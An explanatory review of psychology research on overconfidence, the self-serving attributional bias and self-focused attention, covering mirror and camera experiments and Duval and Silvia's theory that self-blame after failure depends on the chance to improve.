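# Overconfidence and self-serving bias in self-assessment, and the role of self-awareness

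## What overconfidence, self-serving bias and self-focus are, and how they are measured

Self-assessment is the judging of one's own abilities, work or results. Psychologists have studied its errors since the 1970s, in mostly separate literatures. Overconfidence is the overestimation of one's own performance or of the likelihood that one's answers are correct. The self-serving bias is the tendency to attribute one's successes to something about oneself and one's failures to something else, such as the task, luck or another person. Self-focus, also called objective self-awareness, is a temporary state in which a person's attention is on himself or herself as an object.

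Experiments, mostly on students, suggest that self-focus can make self-judgement more or less flattering, depending partly on whether the person expects to improve. It is less clear whether this holds for working scientists, managers or programmers, because researchers who study experts have generally measured the experts' accuracy without studying self-focus, while researchers who manipulate self-focus have generally asked students to explain a result. Any link between the two bodies of work is an inference, and using the word "overconfidence" loosely makes that inference look safer than it is.

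### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the empirical studies and found that "overconfidence" had been used for three different errors. About 64% of the studies concerned overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision.

A person answers 12 of 20 quiz questions correctly but guesses that she got 15. This is overestimation, an error of three questions against an absolute measure. She also guesses that she is at the 70th percentile, ahead of 70% of the other quiz takers, when she is at the 55th. This is overplacement. She is right that she beat the median, but she places herself 15 percentile points too high. She then answers ten numerical questions, such as the length of the Nile, by giving a range for each that she is 90% sure contains the truth. Only five of the ranges do. This is overprecision, because she was 90% confident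 but right 50% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since someone whose ranges deserved 90% confidence would get five or fewer right in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. Seven hits would have been much weaker evidence, because the same person would get seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

It is tempting to read the three errors as symptoms of one disposition, and many researchers have done so. Moore and Healy tested this by measuring all three on the same task. Their measure of overplacement allows for the possibility that a person really is better than others:

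overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of another person) − (actual own score − actual score of that person)

If the quiz taker expects a score of 15 for herself and 10 for a randomly chosen stranger, she believes she is five points ahead. If she actually scored 12 and the stranger scored 11, she is one point ahead and has overplaced herself by four.

In the experiment, 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, and before seeing the answers, students estimated the probability of each of the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly selected earlier participant. Each set of estimates paid 1 + 2*p* − *w* dollars, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the actual score and *w* is the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities. A student who put 100% on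 one score earned two dollars if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Under this formula, students earned the most on average by reporting their honest beliefs.

| Quizzes | Mean score out of 10 | Mean self-estimate | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but wrongly thought they had done worse than other people. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and wrongly thought they had done better than others. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement correlated at −.64. Students saw their true scores after every round but did not get steadily better at estimating them. They were overprecise throughout, with an average of 90.5% confidence in ranges that contained the true score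 73.1% of the time. The gap was widest before a quiz, when students knew least and their ranges contained the true score only 55.1% of the time.

Moore and Healy explain the crossing pattern without any appeal to vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. Before a quiz a student expects some score *m*. Afterwards she has an impression *y* of how she did, which is right on average but noisy. A sensible estimate of her own score then lies between the two:

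estimate of own score = α*m* + (1 − α)*y*

where α is between 0 and 1, and is larger the less she can trust her impression. Her estimate of other people's scores is a further mixture, of *m* and her own estimate, because her own result is only a partial clue to how hard the quiz was for them.

Suppose *m* is 5, α is 0.2, and she weights *m* and her own estimate equally when she estimates other people's scores. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, she puts herself at 1.8 and the others at 3.4, so she overestimates her score and underplaces herself. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, she puts herself at 8.2 and the others at 6.6, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself. Moore and Healy's account requires only that beliefs end up somewhere between the prior expectation and the new evidence, and they do not claim that people calculate like this. They acknowledge that the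 account gives little indication of when overprecision should arise.

A self-estimate that is too high on a difficult task is, by itself, weak evidence of self-flattery. A second problem is that about 74% of the overestimation studies measured confidence one question at a time, for example by asking whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and how sure the person is of the answer. Someone who is too sure of being right on such a question has both overestimated her performance and been overprecise, and no analysis can separate the two. The same problem affects some studies of calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

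Overplacement is widely studied as the better-than-average effect. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The better-than-average effect in comparative self-evaluation*, pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, which makes it harder to interpret, because a trait like honesty has no equivalent of a quiz score to check people's claims against. When most of a group claim to be more honest than the median member, some of them must be wrong, but a researcher usually cannot tell which.

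### A bias in explanation

The self-serving bias differs from all of these because it is a bias in how people explain the causes of events. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers who attribute an accident to the weather, the car or other drivers, and a narrow escape to their own alertness. These drivers may still describe the accident and the damage accurately.

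Suppose the quiz taker sees her marked paper and accepts that she got 12. She no longer overestimates her score, but if she says the questions were badly written, after crediting her own knowledge when she got 18 the week before, she may be showing the full self-serving bias. She could also overestimate without showing the bias, by believing that she got 15 and blaming only herself for the five questions she thinks she missed. A single excuse does not prove bias, since the questions may really have been badly written. To find the bias, a researcher has to compare explanations of success with explanations of failure, and make sure that the successes did not in fact owe more to the person than the failures did.

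The usual solution is to give participants false results at random. In *Among friends?* (Campbell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2000), 128 students took a supposed creativity test in pairs. Each partner sat in a separate room and listed uses for a brick and then for a candle. The experimenter pooled the answers, so that nobody could know who had contributed what, and then randomly told each pair that it had scored at the 93rd or the 31st percentile. The participants believed these results. Those told the 93rd percentile rated their pair's performance 8.48 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, while those told the 31st rated it 4.08.

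They then privately rated who was most responsible for the outcome, from 1 (the partner) to 10 ("myself"). Campbell and colleagues averaged this with a question about who had made the greater positive contribution, which they reverse-scored for the failure group. Pairs of strangers averaged 6.25 after success and 4.99 after failure, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Pairs of friends averaged 5.77 and 5.61, which is not a reliable difference. Strangers who failed accepted that their score was bad but took less responsibility for it than those who succeeded. Asking them only for their score would not have revealed this bias.

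### How large and how general the bias is

Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 503 independent effect sizes from 266 studies. The average *d*, the difference between explanations of good and bad events in standard deviations, was 0.96, which is large by the conventions of psychology. Nearly every sample showed some bias. Their definition is a little wider than the one used so far. They count people as self-serving when they see the causes of good events as more internal, and also as more lasting and far-reaching, than the causes of bad ones.

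The size of the bias varied considerably between groups. American samples had a *d* of 1.05, other Western samples 0.70 and Asian samples 0.30. Children and older adults showed the largest biases. The *d* was 1.28 in samples without psychopathology, 0.46 in people with anxiety and 0.21 in people with depression, who still showed a slight self-serving bias on average.

The size of the bias also depends on which cause the researcher asks about. Mullen and Riordan (1988), in *Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings*, pooled studies of real performances and found moderate effects for ability and for the general contrast between internal and external causes, but small effects for effort, difficulty and luck. Athletes and others seem more likely to credit a win to their talent than to blame a loss on luck.

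Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, pooled experiments on 14 conditions and traits that might alter the bias, including the importance of the task, self-esteem, the outcome the person expected, and self-focused attention. They classed one end of each as more threatening to the self and predicted more bias at that end. The results supported this prediction. On this reading, self-focus is a source of threat and should make people more self-serving.

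All these effect sizes measure the difference between how people explain success and how they explain failure, and that difference can be large because people take more credit for success, less blame for failure, or both. Someone who rates the cause of a success as 9 out of 10 internal and the cause of a failure as 6 out of 10 internal has a large bias by this measure, yet still mostly blames herself when she fails. Duval and Silvia (2002), in *Self-Awareness, Probability of Improvement, and the Self-Serving Bias*, point out that researchers consistently find that people take credit for success, but find both self-blame and blame of outside causes for failure. A *d* of 0.96 is therefore good evidence that people explain good and bad outcomes differently, but much weaker evidence that they avoid responsibility for failure.

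### Protecting the self, or expecting to succeed

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why self-serving bias exists. One camp thinks it is motivated, meaning that people tend to take credit for success and avoid blame for failure in order to protect or raise their sense of worth, or to impress an audience.

Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that ordinary reasoning could produce the same pattern, even in people who don't care how they look. As Shepperd and colleagues explain the argument, people usually plan to succeed, act so as to succeed and expect to succeed. When they do succeed, they keep the explanation that had made them expect it, which is that they were able and they tried. When they fail, they are surprised and look for a cause. Because they had counted on their ability and effort when predicting success, those seem unlikely causes, so they look for one outside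 themselves. For example, a student who has studied hard for every exam and passed all but one has some reason to suspect that the problem was the exam she failed.

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to change either what is at stake for the person or what the person expects, and hold the other constant. Researchers have done both kinds of study.

On the first pattern, Miller himself reported in 1976 that participants were more self-serving about a test when he described it as well validated than when he described it as new and unproven. A test's validity should affect how much a low score hurts but have little effect on the score a person expects. In *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995), people assigned to play a therapist gave more self-serving accounts of what makes a therapist successful than people assigned to watch. Across three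 studies, such accounts tended to appear only when self-esteem was under pressure. This is fairly good evidence for a motive, though participants were describing what success requires in general rather than explaining their own results.

The results for friends and strangers in the creativity test are also hard to explain by expectations alone. Both groups got the same random feedback and rated creativity as equally important to them (7.95 and 8.05 out of 10), but only the strangers were biased. However, Campbell and colleagues did not measure how well people had expected to do, and friends know more about each other's abilities than strangers do.

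People who expect to do badly show less self-serving bias and may even show the reverse, as Miller and Ross would predict. Early studies seemed to show that men were more self-serving than women, but they used tasks, such as dart games, at which men expected to do well. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel, the women showed the greater bias.

It does not settle the matter, because threat tends to rise with expectation. Failing at something one expected to do well hurts more than failing at something one never claimed to be good at. Campbell and Sedikides accordingly list outcome expectations among their forms of self-threat, while Shepperd and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis for the role of expectations. The weak bias in depression does not settle it either, since depressed people have both lower expectations and lower opinions of themselves.

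A simple wish to impress others is less convincing as a complete explanation. In a 1985 experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, people claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they thought the group would see them. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that motive and reasoning work together. People need evidence for what they believe about themselves, but they can accept a welcome conclusion if the evidence allows it and an unwelcome one only if the evidence forces them to. Shepperd and colleagues can think of no reason other than motive for this double standard. Their conclusion seems about right on the evidence, but an explanation that allows for both causes is hard to refute, and it doesn't specify how much each contributes.

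### Producing self-focus in the laboratory

Whichever account is right, self-focus could plausibly change the outcome, because a person thinking about herself may more readily see herself as a cause, or may feel the threat of a failure more sharply. According to the theory that Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund published in 1972, self-focus leads people to compare themselves with a standard, which is their idea of how they ought to perform or be.

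Experimenters most often induce self-focus with a mirror, placed so that participants see their own faces while they work or fill in a questionnaire. The control group sits at the same table with the mirror turned to the wall or taken away. Other experimenters point a video camera at participants, sometimes with the live picture on a screen, or play them a recording of their own voice, while the control group hears a stranger's. To check that attention has shifted to the self, some researchers have participants fill in gaps in sentences and count how often they choose words such as "I" and "me".

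The methods are not quite interchangeable. People in front of a camera may think somebody will watch the recording, so a camera can make them concerned about an audience as well as focused on themselves, and that concern can change what they are willing to claim. A small mirror is less likely to have this effect. Results that hold across a mirror, a camera and a voice recording are therefore more convincing than results from any one of them.

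Self-focus in this sense lasts minutes, whereas private self-consciousness is a lasting tendency to attend to one's own thoughts, feelings and motives. Allan Fenigstein, Michael Scheier and Arnold Buss published the standard questionnaire for it in 1975, with statements about how much one reflects on oneself and a separate scale for public self-consciousness, the concern with how one appears to others. Someone high in private self-consciousness may still be absorbed in a chess game, and someone low in it will still notice a mirror. Experimenters can randomly assign people to sit before a mirror, and can then attribute any difference between the groups to the mirror. Because a trait can't be assigned, its effects are harder to isolate, and people who score high on private self-consciousness may also differ from others in mood, self-esteem or what they expect of themselves.

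Random assignment matters even more because people partly choose when to think about themselves. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues, in *Depression, self-focused attention, and the self-serving attributional bias*, cite evidence that people who are not depressed prefer to focus on themselves after a success rather than after a failure, and that depressed people prefer the opposite. Outside the laboratory, a correlation between self-focus and self-blame could therefore arise because self-focus changes how people explain outcomes, or because outcomes and mood change how much people focus on themselves.

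Self-focus, whether as a state or a trait, is different from "self-awareness" in the everyday sense of knowing one's own strengths and faults. A person can examine herself closely and still misjudge herself, and a physicist can report well-judged error ranges while thinking only about the apparatus. How often the physicist's ranges contain the true value measures her calibration, but not where her attention was when she wrote them down.

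## The first mirror experiments and their conflicting results

Duval and Wicklund's 1972 theory, as described in *Objective Self-Awareness Theory* (Silvia and Duval, 2001), holds that attention points either outward, at the world, or inward, at oneself. A pianist absorbed in a piece attends to the keys and the sound. She is aware of herself only as the one who is playing or, in Duval and Wicklund's words, "as the source of perception and action". If she sees herself in a mirror, she becomes the object of her own attention, a state called self-focus.

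Self-focus makes the pianist compare what she knows about herself with her standards for behaviour, attitudes and traits. Duval and Wicklund thought this happened automatically, without her deciding to assess herself. She might notice that her left hand drags, or that she practises less than she thinks a serious musician should.

A perceived gap between oneself and a standard, called a discrepancy, feels bad. Duval and Wicklund based this claim on the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people prefer their ideas to be consistent. Duval and Wicklund also expected self-focus to be unpleasant most of the time, because almost everyone falls short of some standard. This was the first assumption that later researchers had to revise. In 1973, Ickes, Wicklund and Ferris were among those who found that self-focus can be pleasant for people who are meeting their standards.

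The bad feeling motivates the person to relieve it, and Duval and Wicklund described two ways to do so. The pianist can close the gap by practising the left-hand part until it no longer drags, or she can escape self-focus, for instance by moving to a room without a mirror. Her playing is no better there, but she has stopped comparing it with anything. Both remove the feeling equally well, so the theory can't predict which one people will choose without a further assumption. Duval and Wicklund speculated that the choice would depend on how large the gap was and whether people felt able to close it, but they left this vague.

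Neither of these ways to relieve discomfort involves blame. The pianist could also decide that the piano is out of tune and the fault isn't hers. The early experiments on self-focus and attribution produced opposite results on whether a mirror makes people more or less likely to shift blame this way.

### More responsibility for good and bad outcomes alike

In 1973 Duval and Wicklund asked people, some facing a mirror and some not, to imagine themselves in various situations and judge how responsible they were for the outcome. Hope, Gansler and Heimberg (1989), in *Attentional Focus and Causal Attributions in Social Phobia*, report that those who faced the mirror assigned more responsibility to themselves. According to Silvia and Duval, they did so for both positive and negative events.

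A plausible reason is that people tend to see whatever they are attending to as a cause. In a 1975 study that Hope and colleagues describe, Taylor and Fiske directed people's attention to one actor in a scene, and those people held that actor more responsible than the others for what happened. If attention to oneself has the same effect, a mirror should make people take more responsibility for both good and bad outcomes.

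Hope and colleagues review two other studies that had similar results. In 1976 Buss and Scheier found that people high in the trait of private self-consciousness took more responsibility for imagined outcomes than people low in it. Public self-consciousness made no difference.

Fenigstein and Carver's 1978 experiment is more helpful because they manipulated self-focus instead of just measuring a trait. They connected some participants to a heart monitor and let them hear what they took to be their own heartbeat. A second group wore the monitor but heard nothing, a third heard background noise without a monitor, and a fourth had neither. All four groups then judged their responsibility for imagined outcomes. The people who heard a heartbeat took more responsibility than the other three groups, which gave about the same answers as each other. Neither wearing the equipment nor hearing a noise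 can therefore explain the effect. A heartbeat also has nothing to do with appearance, so it is hard to argue that a mirror works only by making people worry about how they look.

These results are compatible with a real self-serving bias. Suppose that people away from the mirror give themselves 60% of the responsibility for good outcomes and 45% for bad ones, a bias of 15 percentage points. If a mirror raises the figures to 70% and 55%, the bias is still 15 points, but people accept more blame than before. That is hard to reconcile with a simple self-serving account. If people explain events to protect themselves, thinking about themselves should give them more reason to avoid blame for a bad outcome, and the 45% should fall. The rise in blame is also hard to reconcile with the view of Campbell and Sedikides, who classed self-focus as a threat that should increase the bias.

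Imagined events, however, don't give people a reason to protect themselves. A student who only imagines failing an exam has no new discrepancy to feel bad about, so accepting the blame does her no harm. She is also predicting how she would explain a failure, and she might explain a real one differently. The only facts about the event are the few the experimenter wrote down, so nobody can tell whether the extra responsibility she takes makes her judgement more or less accurate.

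Written scenarios can still detect differences in how people treat good and bad outcomes. In 1982, Teglasi and Hoffman gave them to shy people and to volunteers from a psychology class. The shy people took more responsibility for bad outcomes and less for good ones, but only when the scenario was social, not when it concerned a task. So the method can detect a bias that people already have, but it is much less suited to detecting how a fresh failure affects someone looking in a mirror.

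### Blaming the patient

In a 1976 experiment by Federoff and Harvey, each participant acted as therapist to a supposedly phobic person, who was really a confederate of the experimenters. The participant gave relaxation instructions while a meter appeared to show whether they were working. The experimenters controlled the meter and made it clearly indicate either success or failure. Only some participants did this in front of a video camera.

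Hope and colleagues report that participants in front of the camera attributed success to something about themselves and failure to something else. Those who had expected to succeed but failed tended to blame the confederate. Participants without a camera explained success and failure in much the same way, so in this experiment the self-serving bias appeared only under self-focus.

The meter is a strength of the design. Participants could hardly persuade themselves that a session had gone well when the needle showed otherwise, so they could protect themselves only in how they explained the result. Because the readings were false, taking credit for a success was as mistaken as blaming the patient for a failure.

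Expectations, the explanation Miller and Ross would suggest, cannot explain why the camera mattered unless it changed how well people expected to do. The participants who blamed the confederate had expected to succeed, as that explanation requires, but those who expected success and failed without a camera in front of them showed no bias. Stephan and Gollwitzer (1981) count the experiment among those that support a motive to protect self-esteem over an explanation based on expectations. Federoff and Harvey suggested that the camera, in such an unfamiliar situation, had made people concerned about their self-esteem.

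A greater difficulty is that a camera can also suggest an audience. In 1980, Arkin, Appelman and Burger videotaped every participant in a similar mock therapy session. They told participants that a committee of psychologists would review their report of the session, either immediately, with them present, or later, without them. Participants who were not socially anxious took more responsibility for success than for failure, as Federoff and Harvey's participants had in front of the camera. Socially anxious participants did the reverse, especially when they were about to face the committee. Arkin and colleagues thought that the anxious participants were trying not to displease the committee and the others were trying to impress it. Since nobody worked without a camera, the experiment did not test self-focus, but it does show that people on camera may shape their explanations to suit whoever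 will judge them.

Cohen, Dowling and colleagues reported an experiment with mirror and feedback conditions in 1985. According to Silvia and Duval, they found, like Federoff and Harvey, that self-focused people gave defensive, external explanations for negative events. Because Cohen and colleagues used a mirror rather than a camera, their result makes it harder to dismiss Federoff and Harvey's as participants trying to impress others.

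### What exactly the experiments disagree about

The results are consistent for success but conflict for failure. Duval and Wicklund's participants took more responsibility for good outcomes in front of a mirror, and Federoff and Harvey's took credit for them in front of a camera. Duval and Wicklund also found that self-focus made people accept more responsibility for bad outcomes, but Silvia and Duval interpret the experiments of 1976 and 1985 as showing that it made people accept less.

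That reading goes slightly beyond Federoff and Harvey's result as Hope and colleagues describe it, which is that people explained success and failure differently with the camera but not without it. The same difference would appear if self-focused people had only taken more credit for success, and then there would be little to reconcile. But they tended to blame the confederate after an unexpected failure, which suggests that blame did shift. The two reviews give the direction of these effects but not their size.

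Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. The most obvious is that Duval and Wicklund's participants imagined their outcomes, while Federoff and Harvey's believed they had just helped or failed to help somebody. The device matters less if Cohen and colleagues also found that people facing a mirror blamed outside causes. Federoff and Harvey's participants could also easily blame the patient, who might simply have been difficult to relax.

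Self-focused attention may also affect explanations less than the 1973 result suggests. In 1982 Ellis and Holmes told people to focus during an interview either on themselves or on the interviewer, then asked them whether the interviewer's behaviour was caused by their own behaviour, the situation or the interviewer's personality. Their answers did not depend on where they had focused. But the question was about someone else's behaviour, and an instruction to focus on oneself may be easier to forget than a mirror, so this is only weak evidence against Duval and Wicklund's result.

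### Does failure hurt more in front of a mirror?

Psychologists first explained the outward blame by drawing on the work of Ickes, Wicklund and Ferris, which predated Federoff and Harvey's experiment. If self-focus feels good to people who are meeting their standards and bad to people who are not, it should make a failure hurt more. As Silvia and Duval describe the explanation, people were then presumed to attribute the failure to something else because they wanted to avoid this stronger experience of it. A participant who decides that the patient was impossible to relax no longer has to see herself as a poor therapist, so she removes the discrepancy without having to improve or leave the room.

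There is reasonable evidence that self-focus intensifies feelings. Hope and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Fenigstein gave people favourable or unfavourable feedback in an interview, half of them in front of a mirror. The mirror made reactions to unfavourable feedback more negative and tended to make reactions to favourable feedback more positive. In 1977 Scheier and Carver had people read emotionally loaded sentences, and found that those facing a mirror reported more elation or more depression afterwards. These experiments support the claim that failure hurts more under self-focus. They do not show that the extra hurt makes people blame something else, because neither examined how people explained their failures.

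This explanation can also accommodate Duval and Wicklund's result. Attention to oneself may increase the responsibility people take, while the pain of a failure reduces it. An imagined failure hurts very little, so the effect of attention is stronger, and people in front of a mirror accept more blame. A real failure hurts more, so the effect of pain may be stronger. This reconciliation is sensible but rather convenient, because nobody had measured both effects in the same experiment. It also implies that self-focused people deflect blame most when a failure is most painful.

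The socially anxious participants in Arkin and colleagues' experiment are a problem for that prediction. They were on camera and presumably minded failing at least as much as the others, but they took more responsibility for failure than for success. They may have felt the pain and accepted the blame anyway because they feared that excuses would annoy the committee, but if so, pain alone does not determine whom people blame.

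Silvia and Duval raise a more general objection, which they credit to earlier work by Duval and Neha Lalwani. If self-focused people never took responsibility for falling short, they would never change or improve. A pianist who is sure the piano is at fault will call a tuner instead of practising. Yet many experiments show that self-focused people do try to change themselves when they can. The original theory described this as one of two ways to respond to a discrepancy. By Silvia and Duval's count, more than a hundred experiments show that self-focus affects people's attempts to meet standards.

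The objection is not fully conclusive, because people sometimes work on a weakness that they do not think caused their failure. A student can blame an unfair exam and still study harder for the next one, perhaps because a teacher insists or because practice seems a good idea anyway. But it is much more likely that self-focused people sometimes accept a real failure as their own, even though it hurts, than that all their effort to improve comes about in this way.

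The objection does not identify those occasions. Duval and Wicklund's 1972 theory offers one clue. It suggested, without much detail, that people's response to a discrepancy depends on whether they feel able to close it. A participant who acted as a therapist for an afternoon, with a patient who would not relax, had no obvious way to improve. Duval and his later colleagues came to think that whether people can improve also determines whether they blame themselves for a failure when they are self-focused.

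## Failure, self-focus and the chance to improve

The idea that blame depends on the chance to improve goes back to work that Shelley and Virginia Duval published in 1983 and 1987. They argued that two mental systems together determine how people explain their successes and failures. In their 2001 review, Silvia and Duval set out this argument and describe both systems as goal-directed, meaning that each works toward a particular end state, as a thermostat works toward a set temperature.

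The comparison system, which Duval and Wicklund described in 1972, works toward making the self and its standards identical. It operates when a person's attention is on herself. The attribution system works toward a state in which people connect every event with its most plausible cause, an idea that comes from Heider.

### When the two systems agree and when they conflict

After a success, the systems usually lead to the same explanation. If the pianist passes an exam after months of practice, the most plausible explanation is that she played well. Accepting this also brings her into line with her standard for a good pianist, so self-focus should make her take more credit than she otherwise would.

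After a failure, wanting a convincing explanation can conflict with wanting to avoid a discrepancy between oneself and one's standards. Suppose a piano student fails an exam, and the most plausible reason is that her left hand dragged. Accepting this explanation means admitting that she fell short of her standard. She can avoid the discrepancy by blaming the piano, but then she has to believe an explanation she finds less convincing.

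The Duvals proposed that whether the pianist blames herself or the piano depends on how quickly she could correct the failure. If her teacher thinks a week of exercises would fix her left hand, she loses little by admitting the fault, because she can soon correct it. If the teacher thinks she will never fix it, she blames the piano, because a doubtful explanation bothers her less than a permanent shortcoming.

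One can write this as a comparison of two costs. Let *D* be the discomfort of the gap she would see in herself if she accepted the blame, and let *I* be the discomfort of believing an explanation that she finds less plausible. She blames herself if

*D* < *I*

and something else if *D* is larger. Suppose *I* is 3. If she can soon fix her left hand, *D* might be 1, and she blames herself. If she can't, *D* might be 5, and she blames the piano. If she isn't self-focused, she isn't comparing herself with a standard at all, so *D* is 0 and she blames herself whatever the teacher thinks. These numbers are invented, but the last case is a real consequence of the theory and an easy one to miss: people who are not self-focused should accept the blame for a failure that is plausibly theirs, whether or not they can improve.

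Silvia and Duval think that self-focused people can't easily stop comparing themselves with a standard, and may not even be conscious of the comparison or the standard. They don't mean that people deliberately calculate the costs. A pianist who blames the piano may sincerely believe that it is at fault.

The Duvals' theory is more specific than the view of Shepperd and colleagues that motive and reasoning work together. The Duvals specified when the wish to meet a standard should prevail and when the search for a plausible cause should, so an experiment could prove them wrong. If self-focused people blamed themselves more when they had no hope of improving, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

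The theory would also explain why Federoff and Harvey's mock therapists blamed the patient. With little chance to improve and a ready excuse, they had a large *D* and a small *I*.

### Duval and Silvia's experiments

Duval and Silvia tested the theory in a series of experiments published in 2002. Participants worked on a task and then received false feedback that they had failed. The experimenters used a video camera to raise self-focus in some of them. They told half the participants that they could improve quickly and the other half that they had little chance of improving. Participants then judged what had caused the failure.

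In two of the studies Duval and Silvia also measured state self-esteem, which is how a person feels about herself at that moment rather than in general. As Silvia and Duval describe the results in their review, they came out as follows:

| | Told they could improve quickly | Told they were unlikely to improve |
|---|---|---|
| High self-focus | Blamed themselves, and their state self-esteem fell | Blamed something else, and their state self-esteem did not change |
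| Low self-focus | Explained the failure much as the other low self-focus group did | Explained the failure much as the other low self-focus group did |

The third study also tested success. Participants worked on a task where it was hard to judge their own performance, and the experimenters told them they had done well. Those high in self-focus took more credit than those low in self-focus, and their state self-esteem was higher as a result.

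Neither the review nor the abstract of the 2002 paper gives the number of participants, the rating scales, the average rating in each group or the wording of the two messages. The averages matter most, because differences in the same directions could support opposite conclusions about the self-serving bias. Suppose participants rated how much they had caused the outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (entirely). The invented ratings below include two possibilities for people who were not self-focused, and both fit everything Silvia and Duval report.

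| | Success | Failure, can improve | Failure, can't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-focused | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Not self-focused, possibility A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Not self-focused, possibility B | 7 | 5 | 5 |

If the bias is the rating for success minus the rating for failure, self-focused people who can improve have a bias of 1. Under possibility A, people who are not self-focused have no bias, so self-focus makes people slightly more self-serving even when they can improve. Under possibility B, people who are not self-focused have a bias of 2, so self-focus makes those who can improve less self-serving.

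In both cases the bias is largest, at 4, among self-focused people who can't improve. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that self-focused people accept more blame when they expect to improve than when they don't, but much weaker evidence that self-focus makes people with good prospects more willing to accept blame.

The success result is weaker evidence for the two-system theory than it seems, because a simpler explanation also predicts it. People tend to see whatever they attend to as a cause, so a participant who is thinking about herself might take more credit for success without comparing herself with any standard. By the same reasoning, attention to oneself should increase self-blame after failure, whether or not people think they can improve. But the self-focused participants who thought they couldn't improve blamed something else, and only this result distinguishes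 the two explanations.

### Whom people blame instead

A person who won't blame herself for a failure still has to decide what to blame. In *Predicting the interpersonal targets of self-serving attributions*, Silvia and Duval (2001) drew on another of Heider's ideas, that people tend to connect things that resemble each other. A failure is a bad event, so people should attribute it to something else they regard as bad.

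In the experiment, participants worked on a task that three other people had supposedly created, and then learned that they had failed. Silvia and Duval presented one of these fictional people in a positive light, one in a mildly negative light and one in a highly negative one. As before, they varied both self-focus and how likely participants thought they were to improve.

Self-focused participants who thought they couldn't improve blamed outside causes more than the other groups did. They held the negative members of the trio responsible, rather than themselves or the positive member. This result repeats the main finding of the 2002 studies. It also implies that people who were not self-focused blamed outside causes less than the first group did, but it doesn't show which of the two possibilities in the table of invented ratings is right, because the rating of 4 is the lowest under both.

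Self-focused participants who wanted to avoid blame placed it on the task's makers who seemed to fit the failure, rather than on all of them equally. This choice is compatible with the attribution system still being at work. How reasonable it was depends on what made those members negative. If they seemed careless or incompetent, it is sensible to suspect that they wrote a bad task. If they merely seemed unpleasant, participants were blaming people because they disliked them, and dislike is a poor guide to who caused the failure.

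The design also made blaming others easy. Participants knew the names of the three strangers who had made the task and which of them was unpleasant, whereas people who fail an exam rarely know anything about who wrote it. Having these strangers to blame would tend to lower *I*, the discomfort of believing that something else was at fault. Participants may therefore have blamed others more readily than people would when they alone seemed responsible for a failure.

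### How fast improvement has to be

The theory depends on what counts as a good enough chance to improve, which Duval and Wicklund had left vague. In 1979 Charles Carver, Paul Blaney and Michael Scheier proposed that people who notice a discrepancy estimate their chances of closing it, then try if the chances are good and avoid self-focus if they are not.

Shelley Duval, Virginia Duval and John-Paul Mulilis showed in 1992 that a favourable outcome is not enough. In their first experiment, which Silvia and Duval describe in their review, they told participants that they fell either 90% or 10% short of a standard. They then offered everyone a remedial task that was guaranteed to eliminate the deficiency if the person worked on it for 2 hours and 10 minutes.

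Participants also saw a curve of the progress they could expect. One version showed no progress for 1 hour and 50 minutes, then the whole deficiency disappearing in the last 20 minutes. The other showed progress from the beginning, with 30% of the deficiency gone after half an hour and the rest gone by the end. Silvia and Duval call this progress constant, although at a constant rate only about 23% would have gone in the first half hour.

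Participants with a small deficiency worked on the task if progress was steady and avoided it if progress came only at the end. Participants with a large deficiency avoided it even when progress was steady. A second experiment measured how long people took to complete the full course and produced a similar pattern.

In a third experiment, the Duvals and Mulilis replaced the late curve with a fast one, on which nearly 75% of the deficiency disappeared in the first half hour. Participants with a large deficiency now kept working if their progress followed the fast curve, but again avoided the task if it was steady. This pattern appeared only when self-focus was high.

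The table combines the three experiments. Its figures for the remaining gap, in percentage points, assume that the large and small deficiencies in the third experiment were again 90% and 10%.

| Deficiency | Progress | Share gone after 30 minutes | Gap left after 30 minutes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late | None | 10 points | Avoided the task |
| 10% | Steady | 30% | 7 points | Worked |
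| 10% | Fast | Nearly 75% | About 2.5 points | Worked |
| 90% | Late | None | 90 points | Avoided the task |
| 90% | Steady | 30% | 63 points | Avoided the task |
| 90% | Fast | Nearly 75% | About 23 points | Worked |

Everyone was guaranteed success for the same amount of work, so simply dividing expectations into favourable and unfavourable can't explain why some people worked and others didn't. A calculation of benefit per hour can't explain it either. Someone who started 90% short stood to gain nine times as much from the 2 hours and 10 minutes as someone who started 10% short, but was less willing to work when progress was steady.

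Silvia and Duval conclude that people try to close a gap when their rate of progress is sufficient relative to its size. This is broadly right, but the deciding factor can't be a simple ratio of progress to gap size. On the steady curve, both groups closed the same share of their gap in the first half hour, yet only those with a small gap worked. The size of the remaining gap doesn't explain the results either, since people with 10 points left avoided the task and people with about 23 points left carried on. The results do fit the idea that people demand proportionally more early progress when the gap is large. The share that had to disappear in the first half hour was somewhere between none and 30% for a small gap, and somewhere between 30% and 75% for a large one.

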